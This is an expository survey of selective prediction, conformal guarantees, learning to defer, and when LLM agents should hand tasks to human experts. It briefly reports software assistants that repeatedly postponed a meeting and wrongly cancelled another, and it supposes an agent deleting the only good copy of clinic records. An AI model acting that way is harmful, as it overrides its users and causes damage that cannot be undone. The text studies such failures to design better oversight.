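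To see why, take 1,000 scans with two possible labels, and suppose the lists miss the truth on 50 of them. If 400 lists contain both labels, none of those can miss. Provided that no list is empty, all 50 misses are among the 600 scans that the system answers, so its selective risk is 8.3% instead of 5%. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025) give a corrected analysis of the error rate for this two-label case, which they say earlier studies had not handled properly. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, 2025) argue more broadly that it is unclear how a guarantee about average coverage relates to the goals of the person using the set.

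### Why the guarantee can't simply hold for everyone

To exclude ranges that are wrong for every patient under 25, an example from Barber and colleagues, the doctor would need a per-instance guarantee, called conditional coverage:

$$\Pr\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\big)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for almost every } x$$

Here *x* stands for everything the model uses about a patient, such as age, symptoms and family history. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that if a method has this property for every possible population, its ranges have infinite expected length at almost every *x* whose individual probability is zero. With continuous measurements, that includes practically every patient.

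The proof relies on the fact that a sample can miss a rare group. Suppose one person in a million has features very close to those of a certain patient. A sample of 10,000 records has a 99% chance of containing none of these people. A second population could differ from the first only in how this rare group responds to the drug, with their blood pressure rising by 80. Samples from the two populations will nearly always look the same, so the method will nearly always give our patient the same range in both. To be right in the second population, that range must include a rise of 80. The same argument works for any other number, and making the group rarer shrinks the remaining 1% toward zero. Every number must therefore be in the range at least 95% of the time.

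For a list of diagnoses, the same reasoning implies that each possible diagnosis must appear on the list at least 95% of the time, whatever the scan shows. A useless method can meet this requirement by listing every diagnosis for a randomly chosen 95% of patients and none for the rest.

The doctor can get around the theorem in two ways. If the model uses only a few common categories, such as sex and age band, the doctor can collect enough records for each combination. Alternatively, the doctor can assume that similar patients respond similarly. Under such assumptions, some methods have conditional coverage that approaches the target as the sample grows, but this guarantee depends on the assumptions being true.

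### What weaker versions buy

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Running split conformal prediction at 99.5% coverage trivially achieves this. It misses at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss fell in the same tenth of the population, the miss rate there would be at most 5%.

Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this without assumptions about the population. The guarantee is hard to meet because "every group" includes groups formed by picking out the patients the method serves worst. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, 99.5% ranges are 43% wider than 95% ranges. Protecting every group down to 1% of the population requires 99.95% ranges, which are 78% wider than 95% ranges.

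The same arithmetic applies to selective risk. Under the ordinary guarantee, the system could make up to 200 errors among the clinic's 10,000 accepted patients. To keep the error rate at or below 2% in every possible group of 500 of those patients, it could make at most 10 errors in total.

Better guarantees are possible for a limited collection of groups. If the clinic names separate groups in advance, it can calibrate within each one. It can also ask for coverage among patients whose measurements are within some distance of the current patient's. To do this, Barber and colleagues compute the conformal range for every sufficiently large group that contains the patient, and use the widest.

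Whether that range is useful depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, the measure of flexibility introduced earlier for classifiers. For groups defined by distance, it is one more than the number of measurements. If the VC dimension is small compared with δ*n*/log<sup>2</sup>*n*, where *n* is the number of held-out records and δ is the smallest group size as a share of the population, the ranges are nearly as narrow as the best of their type. If it is at least 2*N* + 2, where *N* is the total number of records, the method again can't beat the trivial solution, although that result concerns a slightly stronger guarantee, for all exchangeable data. A clinic with 10,000 records and ten measurements per patient is far below this limit of 20,002. If its inputs are images of 224 by 224 pixels, the VC dimension is 50,177, which is above the limit. Closeness in raw pixels then can't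 support a useful guarantee of this kind, and the clinic would have to describe its scans by far fewer numbers.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, review two other compromises. A method by Gibbs and colleagues requires correct coverage under a chosen family of weightings of the population. Its guarantee is exact for a finite list of groups and approximate for richer families. A method by Hore and Barber gives coverage for a randomly shifted copy of the patient's measurements, which Lee and Ren consider hard to interpret.

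Lee and Ren's own method treats the miss rate as a function of the patient's features. It smooths this function by averaging over similar patients, then keeps the root mean square of the resulting local rates at or below α. The guarantee is exact for any sample size and any population. If α is 5%, at most a quarter of the local miss rates can exceed 10%, because (0.05/0.10)<sup>2</sup> = 0.25, whereas an ordinary 5% average would allow up to half. In simulations where standard conformal prediction already had even coverage, the new method's sets were about as wide as the standard ones. The method limits the share of groups of similar patients that can have high miss rates, but our patient may still belong to one of those groups.

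### Answers that every surviving rule supports

Some methods give a guarantee for each accepted case, but they require stronger assumptions. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) assume that labels contain no noise and that the true rule belongs to a class of rules specified by the designer. Their system keeps every rule in the class that fits all the training records and answers only when these rules agree.

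Suppose a disease is present exactly when a blood marker is above some cutoff, but nobody knows the cutoff. In the records, the highest value for a healthy patient is 4.1 and the lowest for a sick one is 4.6, so any cutoff between them fits. The system answers only when all of these cutoffs give the same label. They all label a patient at 3.0 as healthy and a patient at 5.2 as sick, so it answers in both cases. At 4.3 they disagree, so it abstains. The true cutoff is among those that fit, so an answer they all agree on can't be wrong. This guarantee applies to each patient the system answers for, with no failure probability δ and no averaging over patients.

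El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no other method with the same certainty can answer more often. If two surviving rules disagree about a patient, either could be the true one, and any answer might be an error. The price therefore depends on how often surviving rules disagree. For a finite class of |*F*| rules and *m* records, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;1-\frac{1}{m}\Big(|F|\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

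With 1,000 rules, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the system answers at least 93% of cases. With a million rules, guaranteeing 90% would require about seven million records. In ordinary learning, where the classifier always answers and may be wrong, the corresponding term grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

If the class of classifiers is infinite, the system may abstain on every new case, however many records it has. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example with linear classifiers, in which the data lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other and a straight line between them separates the labels. All the lines that fit the records give the same label to any point inside the polygon whose corners are recorded points of one label. But a new point on the arc almost always lies just outside that polygon, and some line that fits the records puts it on the other side, so the system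 abstains. This is a worst case. For data from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, coverage approaches 100% as records accumulate.

Medical labels are rarely free of noise. Two patients with identical test results can have different outcomes, and no rule based on those results can be right about both. In *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) drop the noise-free assumption and offer a weaker guarantee. Their system is pointwise-competitive, which means that on every case it accepts, it gives the same answer as the best rule in the class. The best rule is the one with the lowest true error, and nobody knows which rule that is.

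The method keeps all the rules whose error on the training records is within a certain margin of the lowest. The margin is wide enough for the best rule to be among them with high probability. As before, the system answers only when all the rules it has kept agree. If *d* is the VC dimension of the class, the margin is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2em/d)+\ln(8/\delta)}{m}}$$

where *e* ≈ 2.718. For linear rules on ten measurements (*d* = 11), with 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, this comes to 55 percentage points. If half the patients in the records are sick, the margin admits both "everyone is sick" and "everyone is healthy", which have a 50% error each. These two rules disagree about every patient, so the system never answers. With a million records the margin falls to about 7 points.

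Wiener and El-Yaniv prove that coverage approaches 100% under suitable conditions on the data, including limits on the noise. But the exact strategy requires finding the rule with the fewest errors on noisy data, which is computationally hard, so they tested an approximation that the proof does not cover. For each new patient, it fits the classifier twice, once forcing the label "sick" and once "healthy", and abstains if the two fits are about equally good. On medical datasets, this consistently beat the usual method of abstaining near the decision boundary.

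A pointwise-competitive system guarantees that its prediction for each patient it accepts matches the best rule's prediction, but that prediction can be wrong about whether the patient is ill. If the best linear rule misclassifies 21% of the 500 patients in the clinic's small group, the system can accept all 500 and repeat the rule's 105 errors while still meeting the guarantee.

### Knowing what it knows

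The methods so far assume that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) removes that assumption. In its framework, KWIK, an adversary may choose every input. KWIK is meant for learners whose actions affect what they see next, for whom assuming a fixed population makes little sense.

At each step the learner receives an input and either predicts a number or answers "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the run must be within ε of the truth. After each "I don't know", the learner observes the outcome, possibly with noise. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a limit fixed in advance.

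Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with *n* regulars. One of them starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain other regular is there to prevent it. The owner wants to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner makes a prediction if all the remaining pairs imply the same outcome. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and observes the outcome, which rules out at least one pair, so it outputs "I don't know" at most 89 times. A learner that only memorised the outcome for each guest list might do so 1,024 times.

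They also show what can go wrong when a learner guesses. An agent travels repeatedly through a small network and has to find the lowest-cost of three paths. It tries the middle path, which costs 13, and fits a standard regression that estimates the top path at 14. The agent therefore keeps taking the middle path and never discovers that the top one costs 12. A KWIK learner detects that the costs seen so far do not determine the cost of one section of the top path. It treats that cost as unknown, tries the path and finds the best route.

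The price of this guarantee is in queries. Learning the probability that a biased coin lands heads takes

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

observations. With δ = 0.05 that is 738 for an accuracy of 0.05, and 18,445 for an accuracy of 0.01. Some problems are far worse. Suppose the label is "true" exactly when certain of *n* yes-or-no features are all present, and the learner has to find out which. A learner that may guess needs at most *n* + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need a number of queries that grows like 2<sup>*n*/2</sup>. For 40 features, that is 41 mistakes against something on the order of a million queries.

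KWIK learning also assumes that the true function belongs to the learner's class. If it doesn't, the limit on queries should still hold, but the predictions may be wrong. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) studies learners without this assumption. In a clinic, a doctor would answer each query, and the doctor's errors could also cause wrong predictions. The framework allows for random noise that averages out, but if the doctor made the same mistake every time, the system would learn and repeat it without ever outputting "I don't know".

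### Uncertainty about whether to defer

In learning to defer, the rejector is a trained model and can be wrong about who should decide. Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, apply conformal prediction to the rejector, so that it can return a set containing both "keep" and "defer" when the evidence doesn't clearly favor one. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) had earlier used conformal prediction to form a set of experts to consult.

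When the set contains both options, neither the model nor the radiologist is clearly the better choice, so the system can abstain or look for a consensus between the two. In a workshop version based on the one-vs-all loss, Fang and Nalisnick reported that both approaches improved on the traditional method on CIFAR-10. The later paper extends the tests to other tasks, including hate speech detection, and reports safer decisions there too.

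The experiments support measuring uncertainty about the rejector. But the conformal guarantee is still marginal, so at the 95% level the rejector's sets could leave out the better decision-maker for all 500 patients in the small group.

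## Why sound single-step decisions do not make a safe sequence

The optimal deferral rule treats each case separately, so it suits a stack of scans better than a task with many connected steps. Suppose a clinic uses an LLM agent to move its patient records to a new database. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, such as running a command, and uses the result to choose the next one. A single-step gate decides whether to call in a database engineer based only on the next command. A sequence gate also considers how that command affects the rest of the transfer.

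A whole move can go wrong even though a single-step gate makes a defensible decision about every command. Small error rates accumulate, errors at different steps depend on one another, some actions cannot be undone, and each handover changes the situations the agent meets later.

### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose the gate accepts 100 steps and 1% of accepted steps are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run without any error is

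$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

If each step in a 100-step run has an independent 0.2% chance of error, the chance of completing the run without an error is 0.998<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.82. A selective risk of 1% would be good for a scan classifier, but at that rate per step, at least one error would occur in nearly two runs out of three.

The same arithmetic gives the longest task that an agent can manage. If each step is right with probability *p*, the success rate falls to *s* after

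$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For a success rate of one half, *H* is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 346 steps at 99.8%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains in the accuracy of single steps can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

To finish 100 steps without an error in 95% of runs, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.05% per accepted step. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 accepted test cases with no errors.

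If each of *T* steps fails with probability at most α, the chance of any failure is at most *T*α, even if the failures are not independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that no stronger general bound exists for separately certified steps without a model of how the steps depend on each other. For 100 steps, the bound is 5% when α is 0.05%, but it rises to an uninformative 100% when α is 1%.

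Real agents' success rates don't closely follow the formula that assumes independent errors. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) measured a 72.7% success rate for one model on chains of 20 linked tasks, compared with about 35% expected if errors were independent, although part of the gap may come from grading that skips some intermediate checks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline but concludes that actual runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

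### Steps that succeed or fail together

Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of calibration. With step-level calibration, a fraction *p* of the steps given confidence *p* succeed. With trajectory-level calibration, at each point in the task, a fraction *r* of the runs given an estimated chance *r* of overall success go on to succeed. They prove that multiplying perfectly calibrated step confidences can give a badly calibrated estimate for the whole run.

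The proof uses a task with two steps whose outcomes depend on one fair coin. If both steps succeed only on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated at each step. The product of the two confidences is 1/4, but the whole task succeeds with probability 1/2. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the step confidences are still perfectly calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds.

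For two steps with success probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the exact formula is

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. It is 1 in the first version of the coin example and −1 in the second. If both steps succeed 90% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 85.5%, compared with 81% under independence.

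In tasks with three or more steps, even knowing the correlations between pairs of steps is not enough to work out how often the whole sequence succeeds. Suppose that step 1 succeeds if one fair coin lands heads, step 2 if a second coin does, and step 3 if the two coins match. Any two of these steps are independent, yet all three succeed a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. For 100 steps with a 1% error rate each, the share of error-free runs can be anywhere from 0 to 99%. It is 0 if every run contains exactly one error, spread evenly over the steps, and 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs.

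Multiplication does work with the right probabilities. Let λ<sub>*t*</sub> be the hazard, the chance that step *t* fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. The chance *R* of a clean run of *T* steps is then exactly

$$R=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t)$$

The hazard can be far from the step's overall error rate. Let *e<sub>k</sub>* be the overall error rate of step *k*, *R*<sub>*k*−1</sub> the chance that all earlier steps succeeded, and ρ<sub>*k*</sub> the correlation between success at step *k* and a clean record up to that point. Lin and colleagues show that

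$$\lambda_k=e_k-\rho_k\sqrt{e_k(1-e_k)\Big(\frac{1}{R_{k-1}}-1\Big)}$$

If a step has an overall error rate of 1% and its errors have a correlation of only 0.05 with earlier errors, the hazard (the chance of an error at that step given none before it) depends on how many runs are still clean. It is 0.83% when 90% of runs are clean up to that step and 0.35% when only 37% are. A weak correlation therefore matters more late in a task, where the hazard is also harder to estimate. With a constant hazard of 1%, only about 370 of 1,000 recorded runs reach step 100 without an error, and only those runs contain information about the hazard there.

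An agent's overconfidence adds a separate error. If it reports 99.5% confidence at each step but is right 99% of the time, multiplying its confidences over 100 steps gives a 61% chance of success, while the true chance would be 37% if errors were independent. Positive dependence between errors raises the true chance above 37%, so the error from assuming independence can partly cancel the error from overconfidence. A product close to the observed success rate is therefore weak evidence that the step confidences are right.

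Lin and colleagues state two conditions on the result that calibration does not compose. The first is that each step has its own local goal. If a step instead counted as successful only when the task could still succeed afterwards, the second coin example would no longer be a counterexample, because its task can never succeed and a confidence of 1/2 would be miscalibrated. But nobody can observe this kind of success while the task is running, and estimating it is as hard as estimating the success of the whole run. The second condition is that a failed step is final. An agent that retries a failed command or revises its plan can still succeed after a failed step.

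### Irreversible actions

Suppose the agent's next command deletes the old copy of the records. The agent is 99% sure it will carry out the deletion correctly, and a botched deletion would ruin the move. The new copy has gaps that nobody has noticed. Once the old copy is gone, the move fails or loses data 30% of the time even if the engineer takes over, and the agent would do no better. If the engineer takes over before the deletion, the failure rate is 2%.

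| Choice | Chance that the move fails |
|---|---|
| Delete now, hand over afterwards | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.30 = 30.7% |
| Hand over before deleting | 2% |

A single-step gate with a threshold of 95% lets the agent proceed. Comparing the agent with the engineer on this command wouldn't help, because the engineer is no better at typing it. A sequence gate compares the agent's 30.7% chance of failure over the whole sequence with the engineer's 2%, and defers. Higher confidence in the command would hardly change the comparison, since an agent certain to execute it correctly would still have a 30% chance of failure.

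A single-step gate can also defer too often. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. An agent that is only 60% sure which file it needs can open one and check. Asking an engineer would waste their time, even though the agent's confidence is far lower here than in the deletion example.

Whether an action can be undone depends on where the agent is working. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator can reset a test database but cannot take back a sent message. Restoring the agent's own memory from a saved copy does not undo what it has done to outside systems. Retrying an action is also risky because the first attempt may have worked, as when a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives.

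Wang and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate the value of recovery. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of becoming irrecoverable. If errors are never repaired, about 10% of runs are clean or recoverable after 100 steps. If an existing error also has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step, about 60% are. The rates are invented, but the example shows that the same rate of new errors can lead to very different outcomes.

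### What an intervention would change

A sequence gate needs an estimate of how much better the task would go if someone intervened. Let *h* be the history of the task so far, *U* the utility of its outcome and *i* an intervention, such as handing over to the engineer. The intervention advantage is

$$A_i(h)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid \mathrm{do}(i),h]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{continue},h]$$

If a successful move is worth 1 and a failed one 0, calling the engineer before the deletion raises the expected value from 0.693 to 0.98, a gain of 0.287. The call is worthwhile as long as the engineer's time is worth less than that.

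The notation do(*i*) means that the gate causes the intervention regardless of the circumstances. Records of past interventions don't directly show the effect of do(*i*), because people tend to step in when a task is already going badly. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that people took over after progress had stalled or reversed, and that the quality of the single next action barely differed between moments with and without a takeover. Comparing success rates between runs with and without a takeover would therefore make takeovers look less useful than they were.

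Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, explain why even a perfect estimate of the chance of failure may not be enough. Two states can have the same risk while an expert can rescue only one of them. In the following example, success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handover costs 0.05:

| State | Risk if the agent continues | Expert's chance of success | Value of continuing | Value of handing over | Best choice |
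|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | −0.60 | 0.75 | Hand over |
| B | 80% | 20% | −0.60 | −0.65 | Quit |

If the two states are equally common, a gate that receives only the 80% does best by always handing over, for an average value of 0.05. A gate that can distinguish the states averages 0.375. Recalibration doesn't help, because it gives both states the same new number. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that any strictly increasing recalibration leaves the available threshold rules unchanged. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, they found that states of both kinds were common at high failure scores.

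A risk threshold is still optimal if the intervention advantage rises steadily with risk. This condition holds under Chow's rule, where abstaining has a fixed value, and when the expert always succeeds and deferring carries a fixed penalty. It can fail when the expert's prospects vary between states.

Intervening can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a break-even point for interrupting an agent. Let *r* be the share of failing runs that an interruption rescues and *d* the share of successful runs that it ruins. If the agent fails with probability *p*, interrupting gains *pr* successes on average and loses (1 − *p*)*d*, so it pays only when

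$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

If interruptions rescue 30% of failing runs and ruin 10% of successful ones, interrupting every run raises the success rate only when the agent fails more than 25% of the time. For an agent that fails 20% of the time, it would lower the success rate by two percentage points.

### Deferring now or waiting

If the agent can hand over only once, choosing the moment is an optimal stopping problem, a problem of when to stop a process whose future is uncertain. Let *D<sub>t</sub>* be the value of handing over at step *t*, with the cost of the expert already subtracted. The best achievable value *V<sub>t</sub>* before the final step satisfies

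$$V_t(h_t)=\max\Big\{D_t(h_t),\ \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(h_{t+1})\mid h_t\big]\Big\}$$

The second term is the value of letting the agent take one more step and then choosing again. Waiting has value because the next step may show that the agent doesn't need help. But that step may also reduce what the expert can achieve later.

Suppose a system has prescribed a pill to a patient with a chronic illness and can call in a specialist. The specialist achieves a good outcome 98% of the time, but calling counts as a loss of 0.10 of a good outcome, so calling now is worth 0.88. After a month, it will be clear whether the patient responds to the pill. About 70% of patients do, and the system can treat them on its own with a good outcome 97% of the time. For the others, it calls the specialist.

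If the month does no lasting harm, waiting is worth 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.88 = 0.943, and the system should wait. If untreated illness does permanent damage and lowers the specialist's success rate to 70%, a late call is worth 0.60. Waiting is then worth 0.859, less than the 0.88 from calling now, so the system should call now. Calling now is better whenever the success rate for a late call is below 77%. The patient is equally likely to respond to the pill in both cases, so the system can't use its uncertainty about the pill to tell them apart.

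Lin and colleagues therefore want uncertainty estimates to be early as well as accurate. Even a correct warning may be useless if it arrives after the irreversible action. Joshi and colleagues' method for medical treatment estimates whether deferring now is better than deferring one step later.

A designer who doesn't know how the process develops has to learn from experience when to stop. *Sample Efficient Policy Search for Optimal Stopping Domains* (2017) proves that the data needed can grow only logarithmically with the task's length. In many stopping problems, observing one run to the end also shows what stopping at any earlier point would have earned. Deferral is harder because a run in which the agent continued alone doesn't show what the expert would have done. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in simulation by returning to the same state and trying each option, which a clinic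 can't do with a patient.

### Handovers change the later cases

A designer usually sets a deferral threshold from past runs. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) let a small language model pass single steps to a larger one when its own uncertainty is above a threshold. They used 100 runs of the small model alone to find the threshold that would give the desired average number of handovers. But once the larger model takes some of the steps, the runs pass through different states, where the small model's uncertainty is distributed differently, so the number of handovers differs somewhat from the target. The effect was mild in their experiments, and they suggest setting the threshold on trial runs that already include handovers.

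This feedback is more serious for a formal guarantee because it can break the exchangeability of old and new cases, which conformal prediction relies on. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes a common form, multistep feedback covariate shift, in which the agent's past choices influence which inputs it receives next, while the relation between an input and its outcome stays the same.

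Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the example of a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The car's designers use recorded walks to compute how far a pedestrian may stray from the predicted path, and the car plans to stay outside that radius. If the recordings come from encounters with a slow car, the radius may be wrong for a car that accelerates, because pedestrians react to how the car moves. New recordings would give a new radius and therefore a new plan, but pedestrians may react differently to that plan too.

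Existing fixes give up part of the guarantee or need further assumptions. Some methods continually adjust the radius to control the average miss rate over time, which still allows several misses at one dangerous moment. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) bases a guarantee of this type on the assumption that after enough errors the system can return to a situation where it errs less. An agent that has deleted the only good copy of the records may be unable to return to one.

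Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead calculate how far a change in the car's plan could shift the pedestrian's path, and enlarge the radius by that amount. If the measured radius is 1.2 metres and the change can shift the path by at most 0.3 metres, the car uses a radius of 1.5 metres in the next round. The method requires a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react, and a first plan that is already safe.

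Another fix is to treat a whole task as one data point. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, in which a language model scores several possible next actions for a robot. The robot keeps the actions that score above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. The researchers set the threshold using example tasks in which every step is done correctly. For each task, they record the lowest score that any correct action received. For a 95% guarantee, they choose a threshold that about 95% of these lowest scores exceed.

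The steps within a task depend on each other, but whole tasks can still be exchangeable. If they are, KnowNo's guarantee covers every step of a new task together, with about a 95% chance that the correct action is always among the options. Separate 95% guarantees for ten steps would allow a failure rate of up to 50%. KnowNo's guarantee is still an average over tasks, and it assumes that the person always picks the correct action when it is offered.

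### Approving an action and approving a plan

A person who approves an agent's actions one at a time accepts each in the current state, and may miss a problem that is easier to see in the full plan. For example, an agent moving records to a new database might ask an engineer to approve each command separately, and the request to delete the old copy may look routine. If the engineer instead reviews a written plan before the agent starts, with steps to copy the records, switch to the new database and delete the old copy, it is easier to notice that nobody checks the new copy before the deletion.

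*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes a research group that used software assistants to manage its meetings. One assistant postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It applied its learned rule correctly at every step, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to the other participants, who would have been less inconvenienced by one longer delay.

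The assistants also handled deferral badly. At first, an assistant that had passed a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then let the assistant decide alone after five minutes, and one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Scerri and colleagues replaced these rules with planned strategies, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting to gain time, and deciding alone only if no answer arrives. They compare strategies by the quality of each party's decisions, the chance of a reply and the harm caused by waiting.

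A system following a plan fixed in advance can't respond to new information. The car in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method keeps to its planned controls throughout each round, even if the pedestrian does something unexpected. Whoever approves a plan should therefore also state when that approval lapses. In the clinic, for example, it would lapse if the old and new records didn't match.

A designer can also withhold classes of irreversible operations before the agent starts, which Lin and colleagues call capability gating. For example, the clinic could deny the agent permission to delete anything. This would limit the worst harm even if the agent's confidence estimates were poor, but only if someone had correctly identified the dangerous operations.

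### When a single-step gate is enough

The total expected cost of acting is the immediate cost plus the expected cost of the rest of the task, and the same is true of deferring:

$$C_{\text{act}}=c_{\text{act}}+F_{\text{act}},\qquad C_{\text{defer}}=c_{\text{defer}}+F_{\text{defer}}$$

If the future costs *F*<sub>act</sub> and *F*<sub>defer</sub> are equal, they cancel, and the best choice depends only on the immediate costs. A single-step gate is then sufficient if it compares those costs well.

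The future costs are equal when the steps are separate, each decision has immediate effects, and errors can be reversed at a cost the gate already includes. Reading a stack of scans comes close to this if a wrong label has no effect on the next patient and a doctor catches it before treatment begins. Sorting a clinic's incoming mail may also qualify if staff can move a misplaced letter the same day. Errors still accumulate in such work. With an independent error rate of 1% per scan, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 scans is 63%, but each mistake affects only one case.

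When experts are scarce, deferring one case can affect whether the system should defer another, even if the cases are otherwise unrelated. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system in which deferred cases wait in a queue. The best rule defers a case when the model's expected loss on it exceeds a threshold that depends on the time and the number of cases already waiting. For some scans, the system should defer to a radiologist when the queue is empty but let the model label identical scans when the queue is long, even if the model's confidence is the same.

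## What can be proved about an agent that may ask for help

To decide when an agent should hand over to an expert, a system needs estimates of how well each would do. An agent in an unfamiliar setting has no such estimates. Most learning algorithms get them by trying every action and observing the results, but a surgical robot that learned this way on patients could harm them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask an expert instead.

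### A chance of catastrophe in every round

The agent acts for *T* rounds. In round *t* it sees an input *x<sub>t</sub>* and either chooses an action *y<sub>t</sub>* itself or queries the expert, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ<sub>*t*</sub> is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe here is any harm that nobody can repair. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs, and regret is the expert's chance minus the agent's:

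$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where π(*x*) is the action the expert would take. Standard theory adds payoffs up and is satisfied if the average loss per round shrinks to zero. By that measure a risk of 0.01% per round looks negligible, but over a million rounds it makes a catastrophe practically certain. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to approach zero for longer and longer runs, while the share of rounds with a query also approaches zero.

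The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. Everything it learns comes from the expert's answers. To use them elsewhere, it needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If the expert took some action for an input *x*′, then taking it for a similar input *x* is almost as safe as the expert's own choice there:

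$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

With *L* = 0.5 and inputs 0.01 apart, the borrowed action lowers the chance of getting through the round by at most 0.005.

### Why the general case is hopeless

Even under this assumption, and with an expert who never errs, if an agent's query rate tends to zero, its worst-case expected regret tends to 1. Unless an agent keeps consulting the expert in a substantial share of rounds, it will almost surely meet catastrophe in some environments.

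The proof constructs such an environment. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the designer of the environment divides this range into *m* equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe, so a query in one section reveals nothing about the others. The risk of the wrong action peaks at *L*/(2*m*) in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges, so local generalisation still holds.

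Take *L* = 1, a million rounds, 10,000 sections and an agent that makes 1,000 queries. At least 9,000 sections never receive a query. About 900,000 rounds fall in them, and the agent guesses wrong in about half. A wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of getting through the run is roughly

$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000}=e^{-11.25}\approx\frac{1}{77{,}000}$$

The expert would be certain to survive. But the number of sections has to be chosen carefully. With a million sections, each mistake would reduce the agent's chance of survival so little that it would survive with a probability of about 78% even if it got every round wrong. In the proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of queries but more slowly than the number of rounds.

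Knowing *L* and all the inputs in advance would not help the agent. But the environment is artificial, because the expert's rule changes arbitrarily from one section to the next and becomes more complicated the longer the run is.

### When occasional queries are enough

Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by limiting how complicated the expert's rule can be. The rule must belong to a class of policies the agent knows, and the class must meet one of two conditions.

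One condition is that the policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary, choosing inputs one at a time, can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. Even a class as simple as "treat everyone whose blood marker is above some cutoff" fails this condition, because the adversary can always place the next patient between the closest two values seen so far. But that class has a VC dimension of 1, and any finite VC dimension is enough under the other condition, which requires the inputs to be "smooth". This means that the probability of an input falling in any region is at most a fixed multiple of what it would be in a uniform draw, so the adversary can't aim at a single point.

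These are the conditions under which ordinary online learning works when no mistake is catastrophic. Being able to ask for help, together with local generalisation, compensates for the danger of catastrophic mistakes.

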